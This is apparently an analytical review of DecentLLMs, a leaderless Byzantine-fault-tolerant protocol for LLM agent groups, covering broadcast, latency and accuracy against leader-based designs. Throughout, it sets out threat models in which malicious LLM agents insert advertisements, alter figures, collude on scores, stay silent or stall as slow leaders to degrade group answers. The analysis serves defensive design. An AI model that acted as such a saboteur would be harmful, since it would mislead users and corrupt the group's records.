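DecentLLMs therefore needs a stronger guarantee, which Abraham and colleagues call Byzantine broadcast. It requires every honest recipient to finish even if the sender is malicious, so the evaluators can agree that a worker has sent nothing valid. Reliable broadcast doesn't require this, so a malicious sender can prevent it from finishing by staying silent. Jo and Park specify only reliable broadcast, and they guarantee delivery within a bounded time only for honest workers' answers.

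### Whether one exchange is enough

Jo and Park state that DecentLLMs "requires only a single round of communication among evaluators", no matter how many of them are malicious. This is true if a round means one attempt by the group to reach a decision. DecentLLMs has no leader whose failure would force the group to start again, so the models write and score the answers only once.

If the evaluators simply send one another their scores and act on what they receive, evaluator 5 can split the group as in the example. To prevent this, they have to compare messages, which takes more stages. *Good-case Early-Stopping Latency of Synchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast* (Albouy, Frey and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that takes max(2, f + 3 − c) stages even when the sender is honest, where f is the largest number of Byzantine agents that the protocol tolerates and c is the number of agents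 that are actually honest. With an honest majority, c is at least f + 1, so the formula always gives two stages.

A malicious sender can make the process longer. Dolev and Strong published a protocol in 1983 that handles messages revealed at the last moment. In stage k, an agent accepts a message only if it carries k different signatures, including the sender's. The agent then adds its signature and forwards the message to everyone. A message that arrives in stage f + 1 carries f + 1 signatures. Since at most f agents are malicious, at least one signature comes from an honest agent, which has already forwarded the message to all the others. At the end, an agent that has accepted exactly one message keeps it. An agent that has accepted none or several treats the sender as having sent nothing.

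According to Decentralized Thoughts (2019), f + 1 stages are enough for this protocol to tolerate any number f of malicious agents below n. Dolev and Strong also proved that no deterministic protocol can always finish in fewer stages. The research notes *Dolev Strong Broadcast Protocol* state that this limit holds when n is greater than f + 1. The limit applies with or without signatures.

For seven evaluators, up to three of them malicious, exchanging the scores can therefore take four stages. Exchanging the answers can take five, because they come from workers outside the group of evaluators, and a worker's signature doesn't count towards the four evaluators' signatures needed to ensure that at least one comes from an honest evaluator. If the protocol is deterministic, the worst-case number of stages increases with the number of malicious agents it has to tolerate, contrary to what "a single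 round" suggests.

Randomised protocols can avoid this increase. According to *Round Complexity of Authenticated Broadcast with a Dishonest Majority*, they need a constant number of stages on average if fewer than half of the agents are malicious. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* gives an average of 10 stages against an attacker that chooses which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts, and 16 against a more powerful one. In a group of 17 evaluators with eight malicious ones, Dolev and Strong's protocol exchanges the scores in nine stages. Randomness may therefore offer no advantage for groups as small as those in Jo and Park's experiments.

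### The protocol that DecentLLMs cites

DecentLLMs cites a randomised protocol called Sonic for its broadcast. *Randomized vs. Deterministic?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sonic, which lets a group of machines agree on blocks for a blockchain as long as fewer than half are faulty. To save time, the machines agree on a block's hash instead of the block itself, and the protocol reduces this task to votes on a single bit. After two phases of voting, the machines compare the bit with a shared random coin flip, and they settle on the bit if the two match or vote again if they don't. Zhang and colleagues report that a fast path needs only two communication steps when nothing goes wrong.

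Sonic does more than reliable broadcast, because it makes the group reach a decision even when some proposers are malicious. But it would need adapting to replace steps 3 and 5. In each decision, the machines select one member and add the blocks that this member has proposed so far, while DecentLLMs needs a result for every worker, either its answer or a shared decision that there is none. The evaluators could perhaps use Sonic's voting on bits to decide whether each worker's answer counts. Jo and Park do not describe such an adaptation. When they describe the prototype, they mention only gRPC, a standard framework for calls between programs, so the experiments may not have included the broadcast protocol.

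The time Sonic takes also varies. Its average is constant, but unlucky coin flips can make any one decision take longer. A fixed deadline for the broadcast would therefore sometimes be too short, even if every message arrived on time.

These gaps matter more for safety than for speed, because the additional stages involve only messages between programs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, messages had a time limit of 300 milliseconds when the protocol had to tolerate ten faulty machines. At that rate, ten stages take three seconds, a small part of the roughly 221 seconds that DecentLLMs took in Jo and Park's latency test. But Zhang and colleagues' machines were all in the same Amazon region, and agents spread across an open network would need a longer limit.

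### What each assumption is for

DecentLLMs assumes a synchronous network, signatures, honest majorities among both workers and evaluators, and an honest user.

The time limit lets the evaluators carry on without a silent worker, but it covers only the time a message spends in transit. Workers also need time to call their models, and Jo and Park recommend a generous deadline for this. If a worker misses that deadline, the group loses one answer, provided that the evaluators agree it is missing. If messages between evaluators arrive late, an evaluator may accept something before the warning that would have stopped it arrives, and the evaluators may end up disagreeing. A longer message limit makes this less likely but slows the protocol, a trade-off that Milošević, Cason and colleagues examine with their synchronous protocol BoundBFT.

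Without any limit on message delay, the group could still use reliable broadcast if there were at least 3f + 1 evaluators. The best-known protocol, Bracha's, takes three stages when the sender is honest, according to Abraham and colleagues. But the evaluators could never tell whether a missing answer was still on its way. They could start scoring once enough answers had arrived, but different evaluators might then start with different answers, so they would need another protocol to agree on which ones to count.

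Signatures let evaluators prove that a worker has sent two different answers. Together with the time limit, they also let a group of seven evaluators tolerate three malicious members instead of two.

An honest majority of evaluators prevents the malicious ones from controlling the combined scores and from giving the user a false reply backed by a majority. Jo and Park's formula is stricter than their written description. It requires f to be *less* than (N − 1)/2, rounded down, which allows two malicious evaluators out of seven and none out of three. This may be a mistake, because the limit they give for the geometric median includes (N − 1)/2 itself.

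The protocol seems to depend less on an honest majority of workers. The workers' answers are not counted as votes, so one honest worker with a good answer could be enough if the evaluators recognise it. If most workers are malicious, the evaluators have fewer good answers to choose from and face more attempts to fool them, but they can still all make the same choice. Jo and Park add the condition that the quality of honest workers' answers is not far outside what one would expect from their models.

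The user has to be honest because a dishonest user could send each worker a different question. An evaluator that judged every answer against the same question would give low scores to honest workers that had received a different one. The group might still agree on a reply, but the blockchain's records of the workers' performance would be misleading. If operators used those records to choose future workers, a malicious user could get honest workers removed.

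### Separate roles and the absence of a leader

DecentLLMs has separate workers and evaluators and no leader, and it differs from WBFT and Aegean in both respects. A design can have either feature without the other. BlockAgents has workers and evaluators, but one of its evaluators leads. A leaderless group can instead consist of peers that all write answers and correct one another.

Separating the roles keeps agents from scoring their own answers, which removes the conflict of interest that WBFT's followers face when they compare the leader's answer with their own. An operator can also use cheap models as workers and stronger ones as evaluators, as Jo and Park did in their experiments. Separating the roles doesn't prevent collusion, since a malicious evaluator can still give a malicious worker full marks.

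The split can also make an attack easier. Suppose an attacker controls four of fourteen agents, which is less than a third, and the operator divides the fourteen into seven workers and seven evaluators. If the attacker's four agents are all evaluators, they form a majority of the evaluators and can decide every reply. With random assignment, the chance of this is 35 in 1,001, or about 3.5%. Jo and Park do not specify how agents get their roles, and an attacker that could choose roles would make all four of its agents evaluators.

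DecentLLMs is leaderless because no step depends on one particular agent. If a worker stays silent, the evaluators can use the other workers' answers, and if an evaluator stays silent, the others can still give the user a majority. Each broadcast has a single sender, but if that sender fails, only its own answer or scores are missing.

The protocol that carries the messages also affects whether the whole system is leaderless. If the evaluators used Sync HotStuff to agree on the table of scores, one evaluator would have to propose the table, and the others might have to replace that evaluator if it stalled. Such a leader would have less power than one in BlockAgents, because the evaluators could check the signatures on the scores. Replacing it would add some network delays, whereas replacing a leader in BlockAgents can require another debate between models.

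## The cost in time and model calls

A group that replaces its leader has to try again, and this takes time. Jo and Park make the delay their main argument for doing without leaders. The argument has four premises:

1. In each round, the group votes on one leader's proposal.
2. If the leader is malicious, or its proposal is too poor to win a quorum, the round produces no decision and the group needs another one.
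3. Rounds are slow because the agents have to call their models.
4. Several malicious agents may lead one after another.

If all this is true, the delay grows with the number of malicious agents. A leaderless group avoids this delay by judging every answer in the same round.

WBFT fits the description best, since its followers vote on a single answer. In BlockAgents the group also votes on one proposal, but the proposal contains scores for all the workers' answers. Aegean fits less well because its leader gathers answers from a majority of the agents before anything is final, so a poor answer from the leader does not waste a round.

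The cost of a failed round is more debatable. Jo and Park count a complete new round for each failure, but the next leader might be able to reuse the answers that honest agents wrote during the failed round.

### How the delay grows

Suppose a round takes time R, and b malicious agents lead before the first honest one. If the leader changes after every failed round, the group needs

(1 + b) × R.

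In BlockAgents a leader keeps its position for a fixed number of rounds. Jo and Park set this number at three, so the group needs up to

(3b + 1) × R.

With seven agents, two of them malicious, the worst case is three rounds under the first formula and seven under the second.

Both formulas assume that the first honest leader succeeds and that a failed round takes as long as a successful one. But an honest leader with a weak model may fail to win a quorum, and each such failure adds to the delay. If a leader sends nothing, the others have to wait until a deadline D expires, and with rotation the total becomes R + bD. On easy questions D may be many times R, because the same deadline has to leave enough time for hard ones.

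### The 221-second test

Jo and Park compared DecentLLMs with two leader-based patterns, one that changes the leader after every failed round and one that gives each leader up to three rounds. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds per question, regardless of how many agents were malicious. Both leader-based patterns took longer as the number of malicious agents grew, and the increase was almost linear.

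This rise follows from how they set up the test. They simulated the message flow of BlockAgents and WBFT instead of running either system, and they assumed the worst case, in which malicious leaders come one after another. Each additional malicious agent therefore adds one round or three by assumption, and the test measures only how long a round takes. If a round in the leader-based patterns also took 221 seconds, two malicious leaders would bring the total to 663 seconds with rotation, where each adds one round, and to 1,547 seconds where each adds three.

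DecentLLMs' constant time also depends on the choice of attack. Jo and Park describe malicious workers that inserted advertisements and changed numbers, and malicious evaluators that gave full marks to malicious workers and zero to honest ones. All of these agents reply on time. Jo and Park say that a Byzantine agent may fail to respond, but they do not list silence among the attacks they simulated. The test therefore subjects the leader-based patterns to the attack that delays them most, but subjects DecentLLMs only to attacks that should not delay it.

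It is unclear what the 221 seconds include. Jo and Park write that they measured the time "from evaluators all-to-all broadcasting their evaluation results". Taken literally, this means the clock started after the models had finished, and the evaluators took 221 seconds to exchange their scores and calculate the geometric median. This is hardly plausible, because each evaluator sends five numbers per answer, and a computer can find the median of so few numbers in well under a second.

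The 221 seconds probably include the evaluators' model calls and perhaps the workers' as well. Those calls would take time. The workers ran models with up to 27 billion parameters on consumer graphics cards and had to explain their reasoning before answering, and the evaluators then had to read all the answers. Jo and Park don't break the figure down or state whether a round in the leader-based patterns contained the same steps.

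The latency results that Luo and colleagues report for WBFT leave out the time agents take to write and compare answers. They calculate the time for a decision as 2nT, where n is the number of agents and T is the delay on one wireless channel. In their simulations WBFT is faster than three older protocols, which they attribute partly to fewer leader re-elections. But a simulated re-election adds only some extra radio messages, whereas one in a real group of LLM agents could add minutes of model time.

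### Worst case and average

If the group chooses the order of leaders at random, long runs of malicious leaders are rare. Consider one malicious agent and the n − f honest ones. The malicious agent is equally likely to take any place among them, so it comes before all of them with probability 1/(n − f + 1). Since there are f malicious agents, the expected number that lead before the first honest one is

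f / (n − f + 1).

For seven agents, two of them malicious, this is 2/6, or 0.33. A group that changes its leader every round then needs 1.33 rounds on average, and one that gives each leader three rounds needs two rounds. The first leader is honest 71% of the time. One malicious agent leads before an honest one 24% of the time, and both do 5% of the time.

The average number of failed rounds hardly rises as the group grows. If n = 3f + 1, the expected number of malicious leaders before the first honest one is f/(2f + 2), which is always less than one half. With a bare honest majority, n = 2f + 1, it is f/(f + 2), which is always less than one. In a group of 31 agents with ten malicious ones, up to ten rounds could fail, but the average is 0.45. The chance that all ten malicious agents lead before any honest one is about one in 44 million.

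Jo and Park's graph therefore shows a case that is very unlikely when the order is random. That case still matters to an operator who must guarantee a reply within a certain time.

Luo and colleagues' formula, 1 − (f/(3f + 1))^k, gives a slightly lower chance of finding an honest leader, because it allows the same malicious agent to lead twice. For the group of seven, it gives 71% after one attempt, 92% after two and 98% after three. If an agent that has failed cannot lead again on the same question, the figures are 71%, 95% and 100%.

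### How an attacker can arrange a run of bad leaders

These averages hold only if the attacker can't influence who leads. In a fixed rotation, everyone knows the order in advance. Suppose the seven agents take turns by number, one turn per round, and continue through the list from one question to the next. Every seven rounds contain five honest leaders, so the group answers five questions in seven rounds, an average of 1.4 rounds per question. The average is the same wherever the two malicious agents are in the list, but if they are next to each other, they both delay the same question, which then takes three rounds. An attacker who can predict when an important question will arrive could try to make that question the delayed one.

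BlockAgents has no fixed order of leaders. Evaluators race to build the first block, and the winner leads. If malicious evaluators usually win, each of them may lead before any honest evaluator does, and the worst case becomes typical.

An attacker can also disable honest leaders, for instance by flooding each one with network traffic as soon as its turn begins. Jo and Park consider leader-based designs inherently vulnerable to such attacks. If only malicious agents fail, there can be at most f bad leaders before an honest one. But an attacker who floods each new leader in turn can cause any number of failures while disabling only one honest agent at a time.

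DecentLLMs is better protected against this attack because it has no leader to flood. With seven evaluators, the attacker would have to stop four at once to prevent the user from getting a majority reply.

### Making bad leaders rarer

The simplest defence against a planned sequence is to make the next leader unpredictable. The agents can generate a random number together when they need a leader, much as the machines in Sonic generate a shared coin flip. The attacker then can't arrange its agents in advance, and the expected number of bad leaders returns to 0.33 for the group of seven. However, the attacker can still flood a leader once the draw is public.

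A secret election addresses the flooding. Each agent uses its private key to calculate a lottery number for the round, and wins if the number is low enough. No other agent can identify the winner until it publishes its proposal, with a proof that others can check. By then, flooding the winner can't stop the proposal. If the lottery produces no winner or several, the group has to draw again or choose among them.

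Keeping the leader's identity secret would help the LLM protocols less than it would help a protocol whose leader sends one message and is finished. In the LLM protocols, the leader has to stay in contact with the group while the other agents call their models, so an attacker would have minutes after the first message to find the leader and flood it with traffic.

The group could also choose leaders by reputation. Among the LLM protocols, WBFT comes closest to this, but it uses trust and quality mainly to weight votes. Its clustering step favours core agents with a high ratio of trust to message delay, and a group could apply a similar test to leaders. If one failed round disqualified an agent from leading, two malicious agents could waste two rounds in total, instead of up to two on every question.

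A rule that strict would soon disqualify honest agents, because they also fail on difficult questions. A more lenient rule would let a malicious agent build a good record on easy questions and fail when a question matters. Malicious agents can also vote against an honest leader's proposals to damage its reputation.

### Making bad leaders cheaper

Reusing the agents' answers when the leader changes affects the total time more than any method of election does. Let G be the time the agents need to write their answers and V the time they need to judge a proposal. A group that starts over under each new leader takes (1 + b)(G + V), while a group that keeps the answers takes G + (1 + b)V.

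In WBFT, every follower has written an answer by the end of the first round. A second leader could propose its existing answer immediately, and the other followers would only have to compare it with their own. WBFT has no rule for this, though. In BlockAgents, the workers submit their answers before anyone leads, so they don't need to write new ones when the leader changes.

Aegean already works this way, since a new leader continues from the latest set of answers that the agents have stored. Ruan and colleagues apply the same principle in the software that runs the models. If too many agents fail for the rest to reach the required level of agreement, the software keeps the current candidate answer, if there is one, and continues with fresh agents.

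The group can also reduce V. If every agent has already scored all the answers and signed its scores, the leader only has to propose the answer with the best combined score, and the others can check the proposal with ordinary code. A bad leader then delays the group by one message deadline, perhaps one second, and wastes no model calls. The argument against leaders assumes that rounds are slow, which is no longer true here.

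### Leaders that are slow but not slow enough to replace

All these calculations count leaders that the group replaces, but a malicious leader can sometimes do more damage by working just fast enough to keep its position. Amir, Coan and colleagues (2011), in *Prime*, call this a performance failure. They encountered it in 2005, when the US defence research agency DARPA had a team attack their system Steward, which keeps copies of a service on several machines. Steward preserved safety and liveness throughout, but one attack slowed it to 20% of its potential speed. Amir and colleagues later found they could slow it to about 1%.

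Castro and Liskov's protocol has a similar weakness. Each machine sets a timer only for the oldest request in its queue. A malicious leader can propose that request just before the timer expires and leave all the others waiting. Setting a timer for every request would not solve the problem, because under heavy load an honest leader would miss some of the deadlines too.

Amir and colleagues tested this attack on seven machines, enough to tolerate two Byzantine ones, with a simulated delay of 50 milliseconds between machines. Without an attack, Castro and Liskov's protocol handled almost 850 updates per second. With a slow leader, it handled fewer than 30 per second, even with a timeout of only 300 milliseconds. With the default timeout of five seconds, it handled two per second. The machines never replaced the leader, so the number of bad leaders in the formulas above would be zero.

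The attacker can also lengthen the timeout, which in this protocol doubles every time the group changes leaders and never decreases. The attacker can disrupt the network until the timeout is very long, then stop disrupting it when a malicious machine is the leader.

Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, measured what happens when a leader holds back every proposal for a fixed time. They tested Castro and Liskov's protocol, a faster successor called Zyzzyva, and their own protocol, Aardvark. The figures are requests per second:

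| Protocol | Peak | 1 ms delay | 10 ms delay | 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro and Liskov | 61,710 | 5,041 | 4,853 | 1,097 |
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 27,776 | 5,029 | crash |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,542 | 37,340 | 37,903 |

Aardvark has a lower peak speed, but a slow leader barely slows it down. Its machines gradually raise the speed they require and replace any leader that falls short, which eventually includes honest ones. A replacement takes about as much work as one ordinary decision, so the overhead is small if replacements happen at most once every hundred requests. Without the regular replacements, Aardvark's peak speed was only 3% higher. To keep its position for as long as possible, a malicious leader has to deliver 95% of the speed the group would expect from an honest one.

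In Prime, a protocol by Amir and colleagues, the machines spread requests among themselves and acknowledge them before the leader becomes involved. The leader then only has to send regular messages whose size does not depend on the number of requests. This makes its job predictable, so the other machines can work out from their own message delays how fast an honest leader would be, and replace a slower one. Under attack, Prime handled about 400 updates per second.

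Prime's group also eventually stops changing leaders. At least f + 1 honest machines are fast enough that no honest machine will ever vote to replace them. At most 2f machines can therefore lose the position, so the group replaces its leader at most 2f times once the network is stable. A group of seven would do so at most four times in total, however many requests it handles.

### What carries over to LLM agents

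Someone who asks a group of LLM agents a question is waiting for one reply, but Clement et al. and Amir et al. mostly measured throughput. Amir et al. object that regular leader changes protect average performance over a long period but don't guarantee that any particular request is handled promptly. In Clement et al.'s main test of Aardvark's latency, 99.99% of requests took less than 15 milliseconds, but some that arrived during a leader change took hundreds of milliseconds.

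A group of LLM agents also handles far fewer requests, so a leader change adds more time and model calls per request on average. At 221 seconds per question, a group that answers one question at a time needs more than six hours to answer a hundred.

A deliberately slow leader is also harder to recognise when the agents are LLMs. Prime's machines can estimate an honest leader's speed from message delays, but an honest LLM may take six seconds on one question and six minutes on another. A leader that delays its answer by five minutes may therefore look like a model that is still thinking. Prime's solution suggests that LLM protocols could give the leader only small tasks that need no model call, such as collecting signed scores, so that the other agents know how long it should take.

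Clement and colleagues also tested Q/U, a leaderless system in which clients deal directly with the machines. Its throughput fell to zero when only 20 honest clients sent conflicting requests, so these experiments don't show that leaderless systems hold up better in general. A single faulty client also stopped Castro and Liskov's protocol by sending requests that the leader could verify but the other machines could not.

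### Counting model calls

Suppose an agent takes 60 seconds to write an answer and 30 seconds to judge answers, and messages take no time. In a leader-based group of seven that follows WBFT's steps, the leader writes an answer, the six followers write theirs, and then each follower compares the answers. A round takes 13 model calls and, because the three stages run in sequence, 150 seconds. WBFT does not change leaders on its own, so the example adds leader rotation.

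The leader-based group can be faster if everyone receives the question at the start. All seven agents then write at the same time, and a round takes two stages, or 90 seconds. If the agents also keep their answers, each further leader adds one stage of six comparisons, which takes 30 seconds.

Suppose DecentLLMs has seven workers and seven evaluators. Jo and Park's formula requires seven evaluators to tolerate two malicious ones. Each worker makes one call, and each evaluator also needs only one because their scoring prompt lists all the workers' answers. The total is 14 calls in two stages.

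| Design | No malicious leader | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating leader, new answers every round | 150 s, 13 calls | 300 s, 26 calls | 450 s, 39 calls |
| Three rounds per malicious leader, new answers every round | 150 s, 13 calls | 600 s, 52 calls | 1,050 s, 91 calls |
| Rotating leader, everyone writes at once, answers kept | 90 s, 13 calls | 120 s, 19 calls | 150 s, 25 calls |
| DecentLLMs | 90 s, 14 calls | 90 s, 14 calls | 90 s, 14 calls |

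The figures count a malicious leader's answer as a call and assume that every agent replies on time. In the worst case, DecentLLMs is five times as fast as a rotating leader that starts over and almost 12 times as fast as the pattern with three rounds per leader. It is only 60 seconds faster than a group that keeps its answers.

With two malicious agents and a random order, the average difference is even smaller. The rotating group that starts over takes 200 seconds and 17 calls on average. The one that keeps its answers takes 100 seconds and 15 calls, only ten seconds longer than DecentLLMs. Most of the saving in this example comes from writing in parallel and keeping the answers, which a group with a leader can also do.

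The number of calls does not reflect how much text each call processes. Each of the seven evaluators in DecentLLMs reads seven answers, for a total of 49 readings. The six followers in the leader-based group read two answers each, or 12 per round. Long answers would therefore make scoring slower and more expensive than the example assumes.

Adding agents increases the number of calls much more than the time, because the calls run in parallel. When Ruan and colleagues increased an Aegean group from three copies of Qwen3-8B to seven, the number of calls per round more than doubled, but the average time per problem rose by only 23% to 33%, depending on the benchmark.

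A group can also save work by cancelling calls it no longer needs. Compared with a design that always waits for every model, Aegean reduced the number of tokens (pieces of words) generated per problem from 5,700 to 1,300 on grade-school arithmetic and from 59,900 to 46,000 on competition mathematics. DecentLLMs can't save work this way because its evaluators are supposed to score every worker's answer.

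### What a silent worker costs

The figures in the table are for agents that respond without delay, and DecentLLMs relies on this more than a leader-based group does. Its evaluators wait until every worker has answered or the deadline has passed, so one malicious worker can delay every question until the deadline by sending nothing or by answering at the last moment.

Setting the deadline is difficult because LLMs vary so much in speed. Ruan and colleagues' full set of timings, in seconds per round, shows how much:

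| Benchmark | Fastest model | Middle model | Slowest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 1.3 | 4.4 | 15.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 45.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 5.8 | 29.4 | 370.6 |

The slowest model on AIME took 64 times as long as the fastest. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 was the slowest in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 8%.

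An operator might set a deadline of 400 seconds so that even the slowest honest model can finish an AIME problem. A silent worker would then add only about 30 seconds on AIME, because the evaluators would have waited 370.6 seconds anyway. On GSM8K, it would lengthen the wait from 15 seconds to 400. A shorter deadline would reduce this delay, but it would also exclude honest workers that need more time, and perhaps the best answers to the hardest questions.

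Classical systems face the same trade-off. *Ambulance* (Giridharan, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) identifies timeouts as the main cause of slowdowns in present-day Byzantine fault-tolerant systems. Short timeouts trigger unnecessary, time-consuming leader changes, while long ones leave the system idle. DecentLLMs has no leader changes, but it still has to choose between excluding slow workers and waiting for silent ones.

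A leader-based group can often ignore a silent follower. An honest leader needs only two-thirds of the voting weight in WBFT, and answers from a majority in Aegean. For the three models that Ruan and colleagues timed on AIME, a majority is ready after about 29 seconds and the full group after 371. Silence causes a long delay only when the silent agent leads, or when an honest leader uses the slowest model.

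With a deadline of 400 seconds and two silent agents among seven, a group that rotates its leader loses 0.33 × 400 = 133 seconds on average and 800 seconds at worst. In DecentLLMs, two silent workers make the writing stage last 400 seconds on every question. If one of the silent agents is an evaluator, the scoring stage also runs to its deadline, and if that deadline is also 400 seconds, the two stages take 800 seconds in total.

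When many agents are malicious, DecentLLMs has the shorter worst-case delay because one deadline covers all the silent agents in a stage. Ten silent workers delay the group no more than one does. Ten silent leaders in a row would delay it by 4,000 seconds, though in a group of 31 with ten silent agents and a random leader order, the average delay would be only about 180 seconds.

The group could use the blockchain's records to exclude workers that often fail to respond. This would also be a reputation system, and a malicious worker could stay in the group by answering promptly most of the time.

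## Approving one answer or choosing the best of all

Jo and Park's other argument against leaders is that a group voting on one agent's proposal may accept a mediocre answer even though other agents have written better ones.

Under WBFT's approval rule, one agent proposes its own answer, and the others each approve it unless they consider their own answer better. The proposal passes if it gets a quorum. Under DecentLLMs' best-of-all rule, evaluators score every answer, and the group returns the one with the highest score.

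### Which answers pass the approval rule

Suppose n honest agents have each written an answer, no two answers are equally good, and every agent can tell which of two answers is better. One agent proposes the k-th best answer. The k − 1 agents with better answers reject it, and the n − k agents with worse answers approve it. The proposer also votes for its own answer, so the proposal gets

n − k + 1 votes.

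With a quorum of q votes, it passes if k is at most n − q + 1.

Jo and Park give an example with seven agents, ranked from agent 1, which has the best answer, to agent 7, which has the worst. If agent 4 leads, agents 5, 6 and 7 approve its proposal. With agent 4's own vote, that makes a majority of four out of seven, so the group returns the fourth-best answer. A two-thirds quorum would require five votes, so agent 4's answer would fail, but agent 3's would still pass.

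With nine agents, the fourth-best answer gets six votes and passes a two-thirds vote. The fifth-best gets five, enough for a majority but not two-thirds. The sixth-best gets four and fails both.

WBFT is slightly stricter than this because a proposal needs more than two-thirds of the voting weight. With equal weights, six votes out of nine are exactly two-thirds and so not enough, which means the worst answer that can pass is the third-best. Unequal weights can make the rule stricter still. If the agents with the three best answers have a weight of 0.20 each and the other six share the remaining 0.40, the third-best answer gets only 0.60 and fails.

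An answer that passes is the best in some quorum, since every agent that approved it had a worse one. With a majority quorum, this is the same guarantee that Aegean gives. It excludes very bad answers, but the fifth-best of nine can still pass.

Two malicious agents among the nine can move the limit in either direction. If they approve a mediocre proposal, the k-th best of the seven honest answers gets 10 − k votes. The fourth-best answer can still pass a two-thirds vote, but it is now the fourth-best of seven instead of nine. If the malicious agents reject every honest proposal, the k-th best gets only 8 − k votes, and only the best two can reach six. An advertisement proposed by a malicious agent would need four honest votes to reach six, and honest agents that judge correctly would reject it because they would consider their own answers better.

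### The average leader

If a group chooses leaders at random and moves to another leader whenever a proposal fails, it returns the first proposed answer that is good enough to pass. Each answer that can pass is equally likely to be returned, so the group should normally expect something better than the worst of them.

With nine honest agents and a quorum of six votes, the returned answer is equally likely to have rank 1, 2, 3 or 4, so its average rank is 2.5 and the group returns the best answer a quarter of the time. With a majority quorum, the average rank is 3 and the group returns the best answer a fifth of the time. Under WBFT's stricter quorum with equal weights, the average rank is 2.

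A higher quorum improves the answer but wastes more rounds. The formula for the expected number of malicious leaders before the first honest one also applies to leaders whose answers are too poor to pass. With nine agents, five have answers that fail a two-thirds vote, so the group wastes 5/(4 + 1) = 1 round on average. With a majority quorum, four fail, and the average drops to 4/(5 + 1), or about 0.67 rounds. Even a group without malicious agents can therefore lose time to poor proposals, which supports one premise of Jo and Park's argument about delay.

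### DecentLLMs' accuracy test

Jo and Park tested the two rules on 100 random questions from MMLU-Pro. Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* describes the benchmark as a set of 12,000 graduate-level questions in 14 subjects, with ten options per question. Jo and Park used up to nine open models as workers: five sizes of Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) and four of Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion). The evaluators were more capable models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

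DecentLLMs answered 71 questions correctly. The figures for the approval rule were 64 with a two-thirds quorum and 50 with a majority quorum.

Jo and Park got the figures of 64 and 50 by ranking the workers' answers and assuming that the leader always held the worst answer that could still pass. With nine workers, this is the fourth-best answer if two-thirds must approve and the fifth-best if a majority must. They didn't run a leader-based protocol, so no agent proposed an answer or voted on one. The test therefore measures how often the answers at ranks 1, 4 and 5 were correct.

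A rough calculation shows what a random leader might have achieved. Assume that there were nine workers and that DecentLLMs' pick was rank 1 in the same ranking. The answers at ranks 1, 4 and 5 were then correct 71, 64 and 50 times. Jo and Park don't report ranks 2 and 3, but if accuracy fell evenly from rank 1 to rank 4, these would be about 69 and 66. Averaging over the ranks that can pass gives:

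| Quorum | Jo and Park's assumption | Random leader (estimate) | DecentLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 64 | 67.5 | 71 |
| Majority | 50 | 64 | 71 |

DecentLLMs' advantage would shrink from 7 points to 3.5 for a two-thirds quorum, and from 21 points to 7 for a majority.

However, a real leader-based group could do worse than Jo and Park assumed. The derivation requires every agent to correctly judge its own answer and the leader's. A follower in WBFT may be a small model that can't recognise a better answer, so proposals below the fourth rank might pass. Malicious leaders would also propose bad answers on purpose. The accuracy test does not measure either effect.

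The figure of 50 also fits BlockAgents poorly, although Jo and Park give BlockAgents as their example of a majority quorum. Its leader proposes scores for all the workers' answers, so the group isn't limited to an answer the leader wrote. Choosing the best of all the answers doesn't require a leaderless design, because a leader could propose the answer with the highest combined score. If it used the same scores as DecentLLMs, it would return the same answer.

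### Chance and the 100 questions

Another random set of 100 questions would probably have given different scores. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.5 points for DecentLLMs' score of 71, 4.8 for the 64 and 5.0 for the 50. The 95% ranges, about two standard errors either way, are 62 to 80, 55 to 73 and 40 to 60.

The ranges for 71 and 64 overlap a good deal, but all the results come from the same questions, so the comparison depends on which questions each rule got right. If DecentLLMs was right on the same 64 questions and seven more, a difference this one-sided would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. If it was right on ten questions that the two-thirds rule got wrong, but wrong on three that the rule got right, the chance would be about 9%. Jo and Park don't report how many questions both rules got right, so it is unclear how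 much confidence to place in the seven-point difference.

The 21-point difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, however the questions overlapped. But it is unsurprisingly large, since it compares the best answer with the fifth-best. Testing the smaller differences estimated for a random leader would require a larger sample, which the 12,000 available questions would have allowed.

### The workers and evaluators on their own

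An operator considering DecentLLMs would want to know whether it answers more questions correctly than the individual models in it. Jo and Park do not report how many of the 100 questions each worker or evaluator would have answered correctly alone, but most of the models have published MMLU-Pro results.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for all four Gemma workers. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested several Qwen3 models and Claude Sonnet 4. Vals AI's *o3* (2025) lists a score of 85.59% for o3. This score is probably for MMLU-Pro, because its error margin of 0.34 points fits a test with about 12,000 questions. Vals AI also reported that o3 ranked first among the 35 models it had tested on MMLU-Pro by April 2025.

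| Model | Role in DecentLLMs | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | worker | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | worker | 35.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | worker | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | worker | 59.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | worker | 60.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | worker | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | worker | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | worker | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | evaluator | 82.4% |
| o3 | evaluator | probably 85.6% |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The scores in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* are all multiples of 1/187, so they probably come from only 187 questions, perhaps medical ones. The table gives Qwen3's results without its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. With that mode on, the 8B and 14B models both reached 74.3%. Jo and Park may also have had to compress the larger workers to fit them on consumer graphics cards.

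Even so, DecentLLMs' score of 71 is close to what its best workers get alone. The standard error is 4.5 points, so the test can't show that nine workers and a panel of evaluators did better than Qwen3-14B or Gemma 3 27B would have done alone. The evaluators probably passed over some correct answers, because if Qwen3-14B alone is right about 70% of the time, at least one of nine workers should be right considerably more often. Jo and Park don't report how often at least one worker was right, which is the upper limit for any rule that picks one of the workers' answers.

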